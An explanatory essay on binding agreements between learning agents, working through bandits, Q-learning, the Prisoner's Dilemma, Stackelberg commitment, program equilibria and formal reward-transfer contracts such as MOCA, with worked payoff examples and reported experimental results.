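# Binding agreements between learning agents: when they help and when they hinder

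## Learning agents, agreements and the question between them

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards or observations it receives. When several such agents share an environment, each one's rewards depend on what the others do, and they may all do better by agreeing on a course of action than by each adapting alone. An agreement is binding when something outside the agents enforces it. Game theorists studied binding agreements long before they were applied to software, but mostly for players who already know the game they are in. Learning agents have to discover the game by trial and error, so an agreement that determines their actions or rewards also affects what they learn.

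### How an agent learns

An agent faces two slot machines, a set-up that researchers call a multi-armed bandit. Machine A pays 10 coins half the time and nothing otherwise, while machine B always pays 4. The agent knows none of this. It pulls each machine once, gets nothing from A and 4 from B, and records averages of 0 and 4. If it always chose the machine with the higher average, it would now keep pulling B and never discover that A pays 5 on average. Many learning methods therefore choose at random a small share of the time, say one pull in ten. If the first random pull of A pays 10, A's average rises to 5 and the agent switches to A. It will waver for a while, since another pull that pays nothing would lower A's average to 3.3, below B's 4, but the average settles near 5 as the pulls add up.

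The record-keeping takes one line. After each pull the agent moves its estimate Q a fraction α of the way towards the reward r it has just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

With α = 1/n at the nth pull, Q is the plain average of the rewards so far. A constant α, such as 0.1, gives older rewards less weight, so the estimate can track a machine whose payouts drift.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Here it is "pull the machine with the higher estimate, except for the occasional random pull". Most tasks have more than one situation, or state, and an action also affects which state comes next. Q-learning, a common method, handles this by keeping an estimate for every pair of state and action. It moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), where r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate for any action b in the next state s′, and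 γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that the method suits a single agent in a stationary environment, where the odds of each reward and each next state stay the same over time.

### Two learners and a dilemma

A second learner breaks that condition. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes the standard model for several agents, the Markov game. In each state, all the agents act at once, and the state and their joint actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In independent learning, each agent updates its policy from its own feedback alone and treats the others as part of the environment.

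The smallest interesting case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single state. The payoffs here come from *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025). The first number in each pair is agent 1's payoff.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | (−1, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| Agent 1 defects | (0, −3) | (−2, −2) |

Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability p. On average, cooperating earns agent 1 −p − 3(1 − p), which is −3 + 2p. Defecting earns −2(1 − p), which is −2 + 2p. Defecting therefore earns 1 more, whatever p is. An agent that estimates these averages accurately shifts towards defection, and so does the other agent, so they end up with −2 each when they could have had −1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own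 policy alone. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

Experiments confirm the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained two agents independently with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, and the pair converged on mutual defection within a few iterations. Repeating the game adds equilibria in which agents cooperate, because a policy can respond to the previous round, but self-interested learners seldom find them (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024). In the experiments of *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), naive learners learned to defect regardless of what happened in the previous round. Learners that accounted for their partner's learning mostly settled on tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and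 then copies the partner's last move.

The same calculation shows why learning among other learners is hard in general. While agent 2 cooperates nine times in ten, cooperation earns agent 1 −1.2 and defection earns it −0.2. Once agent 2 has learned to cooperate only one time in ten, the same actions earn −2.8 and −1.8. Agent 1's old estimates are now wrong, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed. This problem is called non-stationarity, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but not when those agents are learning. More computing power does not solve the problem in general. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved, under an assumption from complexity theory, that agents learning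 independently cannot always reach even a looser kind of equilibrium to fine accuracy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

Stale estimates sometimes restore cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied simple Q-learners with no memory of past rounds and found that they can cycle through long spells of cooperating. In terms of the table, and leaving future rewards aside, both agents' estimates for cooperation sit near −1 while they cooperate. One agent then tries defection, gets 0 and switches to it. The other soon follows, and the estimates for defection sink towards −2. The estimates for cooperation stay near −1, because neither agent now cooperates often enough to update them. Cooperation then has the higher estimate, so both agents go back to it.

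In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, each of two players can put two dollars into a pool that grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, before the players split it. For learners that start with equal estimates, their continuous-time approximation yields cooperation of this kind only if the share of random choices is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The table above shows a rescaled version of this game with g = 4/3, where the threshold is about 0.29. Below that threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the pair cooperates at least half the time or settles into defection. Algorithms that update the estimates for all actions at the same speed avoid the cycle and learn to defect.

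Memory widens the range of cases in which independent learners cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, gave Q-learners a memory of one round and let them explore indefinitely. For some payoffs and learning settings, the agents spent most of their time in cooperative strategies, chiefly one that cooperates after a round in which both agents made the same move and defects otherwise. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar pattern, but defection prevails when learners become myopic or ignore experience. Independent learners thus usually end in mutual defection, but not always, so a study that credits an agreement with restoring cooperation has to show what the same learners do without one.

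### Promises and binding agreements

Letting each agent announce "I will cooperate" before it moves does not change the payoffs. Defecting still yields 1 more, so a learner has no reason to keep its own promise and soon has little reason to trust the other's. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) links this to the hold-up problem in economics, in which agents are reluctant to rely on future cooperation because the benefits depend on what others will do. A binding agreement needs a commitment device, which is a contract, program or third party that makes a promise enforceable.

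Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, measured the difference enforcement makes. Four identical agents represent countries, and in each of 70 simulated years they choose how much to spend on limiting climate change. Before acting, pairs of agents propose commitments to each other and accept or reject them. Without a penalty for breaking a commitment, the group scored between −89.50 and −88.15 across three training runs, worse than the −87.12 earned by a fixed policy of equal effort. A low penalty raised the score to between −85.86 and −85.10, not counting the penalties themselves, although agents still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty stopped the breaches, and the score stayed about the same.

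A high penalty backfired because agents avoided the risk by agreeing to little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average effort they accepted reached at most 0.32, compared with 0.83 under the medium penalty, and the worst run scored −88.53. Three runs of one idealised model are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Still, they show that learners adapt to the terms of enforcement, including by not signing, as they adapt to anything else that affects their reward.

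Enforcement can also fail. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of making a commitment device trustworthy. The device's builders can prove cryptographically that it will work as intended, or someone can watch for breaches and punish them. Most systems in use rely on watching and punishing, because the proofs take a lot of computation. That works badly when a single breach can be very profitable, and the paper cites a loss of 20 million dollars from one such exploit.

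### Three ways to bind

An agreement can bind agents by changing their rewards. The penalties in the climate model do this, as does a transfer contract, which moves reward between agents depending on what they do and can make cooperation the more rewarding choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agreement can also fix or forbid actions, usually through a joint plan that lists who will do what and replaces each agent's own choice. Agents can instead sign over their decisions to a mediator, a third party that acts for every agent that does so. Zhu and colleagues sort earlier research similarly, into payments, binding actions and third parties.

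The practical difference is in what happens to the learned policy. Say both agents have promised to cooperate, with a fine of 1.5 for a breach. Defection now earns 0.5 less than cooperation, whatever the partner does. But the agent still has to discover this, the same way it learned about the slot machines. It defects, is fined, lowers its estimate of what defection earns, and gradually defects less. Its policy still determines every action. The agreement changes the rewards it learns from, so its behaviour changes as fast as it learns. If the fine is removed, defection earns more than cooperation again, and the agent will in time learn to defect.

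A joint plan or a mediator works from the first round because it determines the action in place of the agent's learned policy. A ban overrides the policy only where the policy would have picked the forbidden action, though in a game with two actions, forbidding one leaves the agent only the other. Even a very heavy fine leaves the choice with the agent, although it may look like a ban. Unlike a fixed plan, a mediator can itself be a learning agent, as Sun and colleagues note of one line of research, so an agent that gives up its own adaptation may get the mediator's instead.

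### Bad habits and outdated rules

The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained show an override at its most useful. In each round, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees both proposals and decides whether to commit. If both commit, they carry out the proposals. If either declines, each acts on its fallback policy, which it uses when there is no agreement. By the end of training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents proposed cooperation and committed to it with a probability close to 1. Under their fallback policies, the probability of cooperating had gone to 0. Without an agreement they would have defected every time, so committing gave them a better joint plan.

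It is just as easy to construct a case where an agreement replaces a good adaptation with an outdated rule. Suppose, in the slot machine example, that an agreement with another agent obliges the first one to pull A, the better machine. After 500 pulls, A starts paying 5 coins half the time instead of 10. If the agent were free and used a constant α, its estimate for A would fall toward 2.5 and it would switch to B, which still pays 4. The bound agent keeps pulling A and earns on average 1.5 coins less per pull than it would from B until the agreement ends.

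The two agreements cannot be told apart by their wording. The first overrides a policy that was reasonable for each agent but bad for the pair. The second overrides a policy that would have responded correctly to a change nobody foresaw. Whether binding helps depends on which kind of policy it overrides, how long the override lasts, and whether the agents can still learn enough in the meantime to notice that the terms are out of date.

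### Two kinds of weaker agent

An agreement that raises the total payoff can still be bad for one side, and people worry about the weaker side. "Weaker" can refer to two different handicaps, which studies often don't distinguish.

One problem is that some agents know less than others. Sun and colleagues give an example from trading on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Whoever decides the order of pending trades sees them before they take effect, can simulate the outcome, and can insert their own trade just before or after someone else's. Ordinary traders lose money because they lack this information.

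The other is having less bargaining power, usually because an agent has a worse disagreement payoff (what it expects to get without an agreement) or because somebody else writes the terms. Sun and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from coordination. The same can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent gets −2 without an agreement and mutual cooperation brings the pair −2 in total, a joint gain of 2. If payments between the agents are possible and agent 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep just under 0 for itself and leave agent 2 just above −2. Agent 2 would still be right to sign. This can happen even when both agents know the payoffs perfectly, so better information would not help agent 2.

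One agent can also know less while the other has less bargaining power. For example, a specialist may know a task better than anyone but have a weak bargaining position because it has only one possible partner. An agent that knows less may gain more from a joint plan drawn up by a better-informed partner than from anything it would have learned alone. The same plan may lock an agent with less bargaining power into a poor share. The climate experiment cannot separate the two cases because its four agents are identical. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues list bargaining power among the differences between countries that their set-up leaves out.

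## Why giving up a choice can pay: commitment in game theory

An agreement that fixes what an agent does leaves it with fewer options. This cannot help a rational agent acting alone, since it could have ignored the extra options. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who visibly gives up an option can end up better off, because other people react to it. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 50 for a painting and a buyer would pay up to 100. The seller sends a representative with irrevocable orders not to go below 90. If the buyer knows about the orders, they have to choose between paying 90 and going without. Otherwise, they may hold out for 70, and then there is no sale.

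Businesses use many such commitment devices. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) mentions prices advertised in advance, and airline websites whose short menus commit the airline not to discuss anything else. An agent can also gain by giving up knowledge. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that a software agent could commit to forget whatever it doesn't buy, so that the seller can safely let it inspect the information first.

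### One side commits

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) presents a small game in which a player benefits from commitment. The row player chooses U or D, the column player chooses L or R, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The row player gets 1 from U and 0 from D when the column player plays L, and 3 from U and 2 from D when the column player plays R. U is always better by 1, so an independent learner settles on U. The column player then does best with L, and both get 1.

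If the row player is bound to D, the column player gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it switches to R, and the row player gets 2. The learner was right that U beats D against any fixed partner, but it treated the partner as part of the environment and missed that the partner's choice depends on the learner's. Announcing D without being bound to it would not work, because the row player would gain 1 by playing U instead. Bare promises fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason.

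A column player that is learning can find out about the commitment from its own rewards, but that takes time. The row player gets 0 per round instead of 1 until the column player switches to R, and 2 per round afterwards. The commitment therefore benefits the row player only if the column player plays R in more than half of the rounds it covers.

The row player can do better still by committing to a random mix in which it plays D with probability q. The column player expects 1 − q from L and q from R, so it picks R whenever q is above ½. The row player then earns 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q, which is 2.49 at q = 0.51 and approaches 2.5 as q falls towards ½. At exactly ½ the column player is indifferent, and the row player gets 2.5 only if the column player picks R. The row player has to commit to the mix itself. If it tossed a coin and then visibly committed to the result, the column player would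 answer U with L and D with R, and the row player would average 1.5.

Economists call the committing player the leader and the other the follower, and name the set-up after Heinrich von Stackelberg. In 2006 Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the leader's best mix. For each of the follower's actions, the method looks at the mixes to which that action is a best reply and finds the one that earns the leader the most. It then picks the best of these mixes. Each search is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. In the game above, L is a best reply when q is at most ½, and the leader does best in that range with q = 0, which earns 1. R is a best reply when q is at least ½, and the leader does best in that range with q = ½, which earns 2.5.

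If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, committing to the best mix never leaves the leader worse off than in an equilibrium of the original game because, as Conitzer explains, the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy and get at least its equilibrium payoff. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off, as when a player commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors and the follower plays paper. The leader's commitment can also hurt the follower. Here the follower gets 1 without a commitment or when the row player commits to D, but only 0.5 under the even mix. When both players can commit, each may have reason to commit first.

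### What the follower notices

The step from 2 to 2.5 is fragile. At q = 0.51, if the column player mistakenly chooses L, it loses only 0.02, but the row player loses 2. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this kind of fragility is typical. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a single action or a mix at which the follower has another, equally good reply that would hurt the leader. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a best commitment to a single action almost never has this weakness.

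The leader can avoid the tie by playing D with probability 0.51 instead of ½, and in almost all games a small change like this barely lowers its payoff against a follower that replies exactly. But learners don't reply exactly, and one would need to watch roughly 10,000 rounds to tell a leader that plays D 51% of the time from one that plays it half the time. If the leader played D 75% of the time, the learner would need fewer than 20 rounds, and the leader would still earn 2.25. Against a learner, 75% is therefore probably the better commitment.

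*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. In the worked game, suppose the column player is certain that the row player commits to D, but occasionally misreads the commitment. When it sees U, it assumes it has misread and plays R anyway. But then the row player can commit to U and get 3 instead of 2, so there is no equilibrium in which it commits to D for certain. The argument depends on the follower trusting its theory of the leader more than its own observations. A learner that plays many rounds under one commitment bases its choices on its average rewards, so occasional misreadings should do less damage.

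### When both sides give up actions

In Renou's *Commitment games* (2009), every player can commit by giving up some of its strategies, and the players then play the game that remains. As Zhu and colleagues note, this can help when giving up a threat encourages others to cooperate, but it cannot bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The payoffs used earlier show why. Suppose agent 1 gives up defection. If agent 2 can still defect, it does, and agent 1 gets −3 instead of −2. If agent 2 has also given up defection, agent 1 gets −1 instead of 0. Either way, giving up defection lowers agent 1's payoff by 1. In Conitzer's game, the row player gained because the column player's best reply depended on what the row player did. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is always to defect, so giving up an action does not change how the partner behaves.

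Repetition changes this. Renou shows that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in Prisoner's Dilemmas repeated a fixed number of times. A strategy for the repeated game is a plan for responding to the partner, so committing to one can give the partner a reason to cooperate. If agent 1 commits to tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, its actions depend on agent 2's, so agent 2 does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. Agent 2 then gets −9 and agent 1 gets −12. Without the commitment, two rational agents would defect throughout and get −20 each.

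### Commitments that depend on other commitments

In a game played only once, an agent has no previous round to respond to. It could instead make its commitment depend on its partner's, but such conditions easily become circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price 50 dollars below any competitor's. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues solve this by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each advertisement must then name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

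They illustrate this with a divorce that has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer or go without. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer, whose intentions it cannot see. With the payoffs used above, agent 1 gets:

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2: flexible lawyer | Agent 2: tough lawyer | Agent 2: no lawyer, cooperates | Agent 2: no lawyer, defects |
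|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Tough lawyer | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | −3 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| No lawyer, defects | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse has hired one too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and they then cooperate. Neither has to commit, since either can still go without a lawyer.

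The general result is the commitment folk theorem, named for its resemblance to an older result about repeated games. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of voluntary commitment devices. The resulting commitment game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions: the players could produce the pair by coordinating their actions, at random if necessary, and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff.

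The proof needs a way to draw lots without a trusted third party. Take a game in which two players can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. A fair draw for the 10 would give each player 5 on average. Each player submits a plan for the draw, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If the plans match, the device adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to pick the winner. As long as one player chooses its number at random, the result is random whatever number the other submits, so neither can rig the draw. If the plans differ, both play their fallback action, which here is to fight, so a player that submits a different plan can get at most 2.

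The theorem assumes that both players know all the payoffs and that each device reads the other correctly. Somebody must also supply the devices and make sure that every combination has a definite outcome. Even then, the theorem only shows that cooperation is possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the commitment game. Another equilibrium is a plan to toss a coin between mutual cooperation and a round in which only agent 1 cooperates. That plan gives agent 2 an average of −0.5 and agent 1 an average of −2, which is no better for agent 1 than having no agreement. The players have to settle on the same plan, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that they could do so by talking first. The theorem does not address how learners would find a good plan by trial and error.

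### Programs that read each other

A player can make a conditional commitment by submitting a program. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's program as text before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, so each player gets −1. A player that submits any other program faces defection and gets at most −2, so neither player gains by changing its program alone. The programs avoid circularity because they only compare texts and don't have to predict each other's actions.

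For other games, the shared program lists an action and a punishment for each player. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out that player's punishment. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for this set-up, but his programs make their random choices independently. In the fighting game, two such programs with equal payoffs can earn at most 3⅛ each, by fighting with probability ⅝, compared with 5 each from the shared draw.

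Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". An extra blank line in one program is enough to make both players defect. The problem is worse for learning agents, because if a program's text includes what the agent has learned, two identical agents stop being identical as soon as their experience differs. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run the other player's program and respond to what it does. These are less brittle because they treat programs that behave alike in the same way.

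*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots can find this proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Most learned policies can't use such proofs, because an agent can't easily interpret the millions of parameters in another agent's neural network. Lin and colleagues therefore had language models write policies as readable code and revise them in response to the partner's code. This worked in several coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task. The agents in these tasks had little reason to exploit each other, so it is uncertain whether the approach would sustain cooperation in a social dilemma.

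### Promises of payment

Binding promises to pay seem simpler, since nobody has to read anyone else's program. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people whose actions affect one another should be able to reach an efficient outcome by contract if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) tests this idea. In its model, all players simultaneously make public, enforceable promises to pay one another amounts that depend on what everyone does. Then they play the game with those payments included.

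In one of their examples, two players can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3. The game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | (2, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Player 1 does not | (4, −1) | (0, 0) |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing. When both contribute, the payments cancel out and each player gets 2.

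But player 1 can do better by changing its promise. It promises player 2 a payment of 10 if player 1 itself contributes, and 1.1 if player 2 contributes alone. The first promise removes player 1's own incentive to contribute. Player 2 then gets 0.1 from contributing and 0 from not contributing, so it contributes alone. Player 1 earns 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 instead of 2, but the pair's total falls from 4 to 3.

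Player 2 could do the same. Neither can prevent this with a different promise, because the other can always promise to hand back whatever it receives. Each player can therefore secure almost 3 by changing its own promise. Together they can earn at most 4, so under any promises that support mutual contribution, at least one player would gain by changing its own. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, trace the failure to a second prisoner's dilemma over the promises themselves. According to Jackson and Wilkie, promises can even lead to inefficient outcomes in a game that had an efficient equilibrium without them.

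Whether promises can support cooperation depends on the exact payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, agent 1 could defect for 0 and pay agent 2 just over 1 to cooperate, but that would leave it with slightly less than the −1 it gets from mutual cooperation. Promises of 1 each can therefore support cooperation in that game, though only just, because they leave each agent indifferent between its two actions.

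Jackson and Wilkie expect people to respond to such failures by limiting which promises are allowed or by turning to a third party whose rulings bind everyone. Putting the transfers in a single contract that takes effect only if both players accept it would also stop player 1 from rewriting its half alone. This helps explain why theorems about such contracts can be more favourable.

### What the players already know

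All these results assume that the players know the game. Jackson and Wilkie treat the payoffs as common knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues prove their theorem for games of complete information. Earlier methods for computing a leader's best commitment also took the payoffs as given, according to *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009).

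Kalai and colleagues give one example in which the players know different things. A treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there, and player 2 lives at the second and knows the same about it. They cannot talk, and without commitments they find the treasure at most two times in three. With commitments, each can choose a "stubborn" device, which keeps the player at home, or a "flexible" one, which sends the player to a stubborn partner's home, or to the third place if the partner is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at its own home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet at the treasure. The players use the devices to share what they already know, but neither has to learn anything new from experience.

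In Conitzer's game, a row player that knows the whole table loses no information by binding itself to D, but a learner might. Suppose that the payoff from U against L rises from 1 to 4 after the learner has committed. A free learner that was playing U would notice in the next round. The bound learner keeps earning 2 from D and never plays U, so it can't tell from its rewards that it could now be earning twice as much.

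## Agreements that change rewards and leave actions free

An agreement that only rewards or penalises agents for their actions leaves them free to keep trying alternatives, but it doesn't affect their behaviour until they learn to respond to it.

### Formal contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, defined such agreements for Markov games in general. A contract θ gives each agent i a transfer θᵢ(s, a), positive or negative, for every state s and joint action a. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating or destroying any. While it is in force, agent i learns from

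R′ᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract and each of the others accepts or rejects it. If they all accept, the contract binds everyone for the whole game. If anyone rejects it, all the agents play for the original rewards. *CoopEval* (2026) uses the same unanimity rule for payment contracts between language models.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one possible contract makes any agent that defects pay 1.5 to the other. The payoffs become:

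| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Agent 1 defects | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−2, −2) |

When both defect, the two payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, as it did under the fine of 1.5 in the earlier example. Any transfer above 1 would make cooperating the better choice, but at 1.5 each agent gets half of the pair's total in every cell, so whatever is best for the pair is also best for each agent. If the 1.5 went to an outsider instead, the pair would lose it with every breach.

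### Who gets the gain

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts like this can in principle solve every social dilemma in which all agents see the full state. If the set of available contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts yields the highest total reward the agents could achieve. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply from every point the game could reach, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out, such as a threat to reject any contract that gives it less than half the gain.

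The proof uses what economists call a forcing contract. Let W be the highest possible total, and let dⱼ be agent j's disagreement payoff. The proposer picks a plan that achieves W and attaches a transfer to every departure from it, large enough that no agent gains by departing. It then adds fixed payments that leave each other agent j with exactly dⱼ. These agents have no reason to refuse, and the proposer keeps W minus the sum of their disagreement payoffs.

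No other contract can earn the proposer more, since the total cannot exceed W and no agent accepts less than its disagreement payoff. A contract that led to a lower total would leave the proposer with less than it could have had, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium. An agent offered exactly dⱼ is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but in equilibrium it accepts. If it refused, the proposer would have to offer slightly more than dⱼ, and no such offer would be best because a slightly smaller one would also be accepted.

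By the same argument, the proposer takes the whole gain, as with the take-it-or-leave-it offer earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 can propose the 1.5 transfer for defecting together with a payment of 1 from agent 2 on signing. Both then cooperate. Agent 1 gets 0, and agent 2 gets −2, the same as it would get without a contract.

Limiting which contracts the agents can propose can prevent this. If they can only set the size of the transfer for defecting, agent 1 cannot demand a transfer from agent 2 for signing, and both get −1. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest such limits to designers who care about fairness, but warn that they may reduce the total reward. In one of their test games, for example, cars ahead of an ambulance lose time by letting it pass, so they will not agree to do so unless the ambulance can transfer some of its reward to them.

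The theorem also requires a single proposer. With two or more, an agent may steer the game towards states where it would do well without a contract, so that the next proposer has to offer it more. The resulting equilibria can be inefficient, much as when Jackson and Wilkie's players each write their own promises. The journal version, by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also covers agents that see only part of the state. For these agents, the guarantee is only that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, not necessarily to the optimum.

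### Learning what a contract is worth

An equilibrium describes agents that already know how everyone will behave under each contract, but learning agents have to find this out, and a contract may look worthless until they do. Suppose two agents have learned to defect before either proposes the 1.5 transfer. The first time the contract is in force, both still defect, so their payments cancel out and each gets −2, the same as without a contract. Neither has a reason to sign again, and without signing they can't learn to play differently under the contract. They may never discover that it could bring them −1 each.

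In a game this small, a few random moves are enough to escape the trap. Games with many states are harder, because agents may need thousands of episodes to learn a good response to one contract, and by then the proposer may have settled on another for poor reasons. Christoffersen and colleagues first used standard methods to train proposals, acceptances and play together, an approach they call vanilla contracting. It worked in simple games but often failed in complex ones.

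Their remedy is a training procedure called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which separates learning to play from learning to negotiate. For the first nine-tenths of training, the program draws a contract at random for each episode and enforces it, and the agents learn to play under it without negotiating. The contract is part of what they observe, so one policy can learn a different response to each contract. By the end of this phase, every agent has an estimate of what each contract is worth to it. Because the contracts are drawn at random, early guesses about which ones are worth trying do not distort these estimates.

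The program then freezes the agents' play and trains only their proposals and their decisions to accept. Early in this phase, nearly every proposal in a large group would fail if everyone had to accept. If each of seven other agents accepts half the time, all seven accept only once in 128 proposals, so the proposer learns very slowly what its contracts would have achieved. MOCA therefore samples a few of the other agents in each episode and counts only their answers. Sampling two agents worked well in every game, and at the same acceptance rate it lets one proposal in four through. Christoffersen and colleagues say that the split between the phases is arbitrary.

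MOCA solves the learning problem by imposing contracts on agents without their consent during most of training, including some contracts that are bad for them. This is harmless in a simulator, but agents that had to learn while real money changed hands might not agree to it.

### Results in five games

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In each game, the agents could negotiate one number, the transfer size θ.

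| Game | What tempts each agent | Transfer | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting | A defector pays θ, split among the others | 0 to the number of agents |
| Public Goods | Contributing little to a common pool | An agent that contributes a share a pays θ(1 − a), split among the others | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | Eating apples where few are left to regrow | An agent pays θ for each apple with fewer than 4 others near it | 0 to 10 |
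| Cleanup | Leaving the others to clear the waste that stops apples growing | The others pay θ for each piece of waste an agent clears | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | Merging ahead of an ambulance | The ambulance pays θ for each unit of distance a car is behind it, and cars ahead of it pay at the same rate | 0 to 100 |

Training with agreements was compared with three other methods. In separate training, each agent learned alone from its own reward. Gifting let agents give each other reward as an extra action, without committing to it in advance. Joint training treated the group as a single learner that maximised total reward. Each method had 1 million plays of the first two games and 5 million time steps of the others, in five independent runs.

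Agents trained separately settled on poor outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, and so did agents that could give each other gifts. The gifting result agrees with an earlier proof that gifting leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. An agent that can decide about the gift afterwards has no reason to make it. With contracts, groups of two, four and eight agents reached the highest possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

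In Harvest and Cleanup, vanilla contracting failed as the groups grew, while MOCA matched or beat joint training, often by a wide margin. The two-agent versions were exceptions because two agents on a large map barely get in each other's way, so they face little dilemma. In two-agent Harvest, separate learners did about as well as MOCA. In Emergency Merge, where each time step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by only 1, both kinds of contracting did about as well as joint training and far better than separate training.

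MOCA did worse than vanilla contracting in Public Goods. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that the best behaviour there, contributing everything, is so easy that agents are likely to stumble on it early under a good contract. Vanilla contracting then saves time by concentrating on that contract, while MOCA keeps training agents under bad ones.

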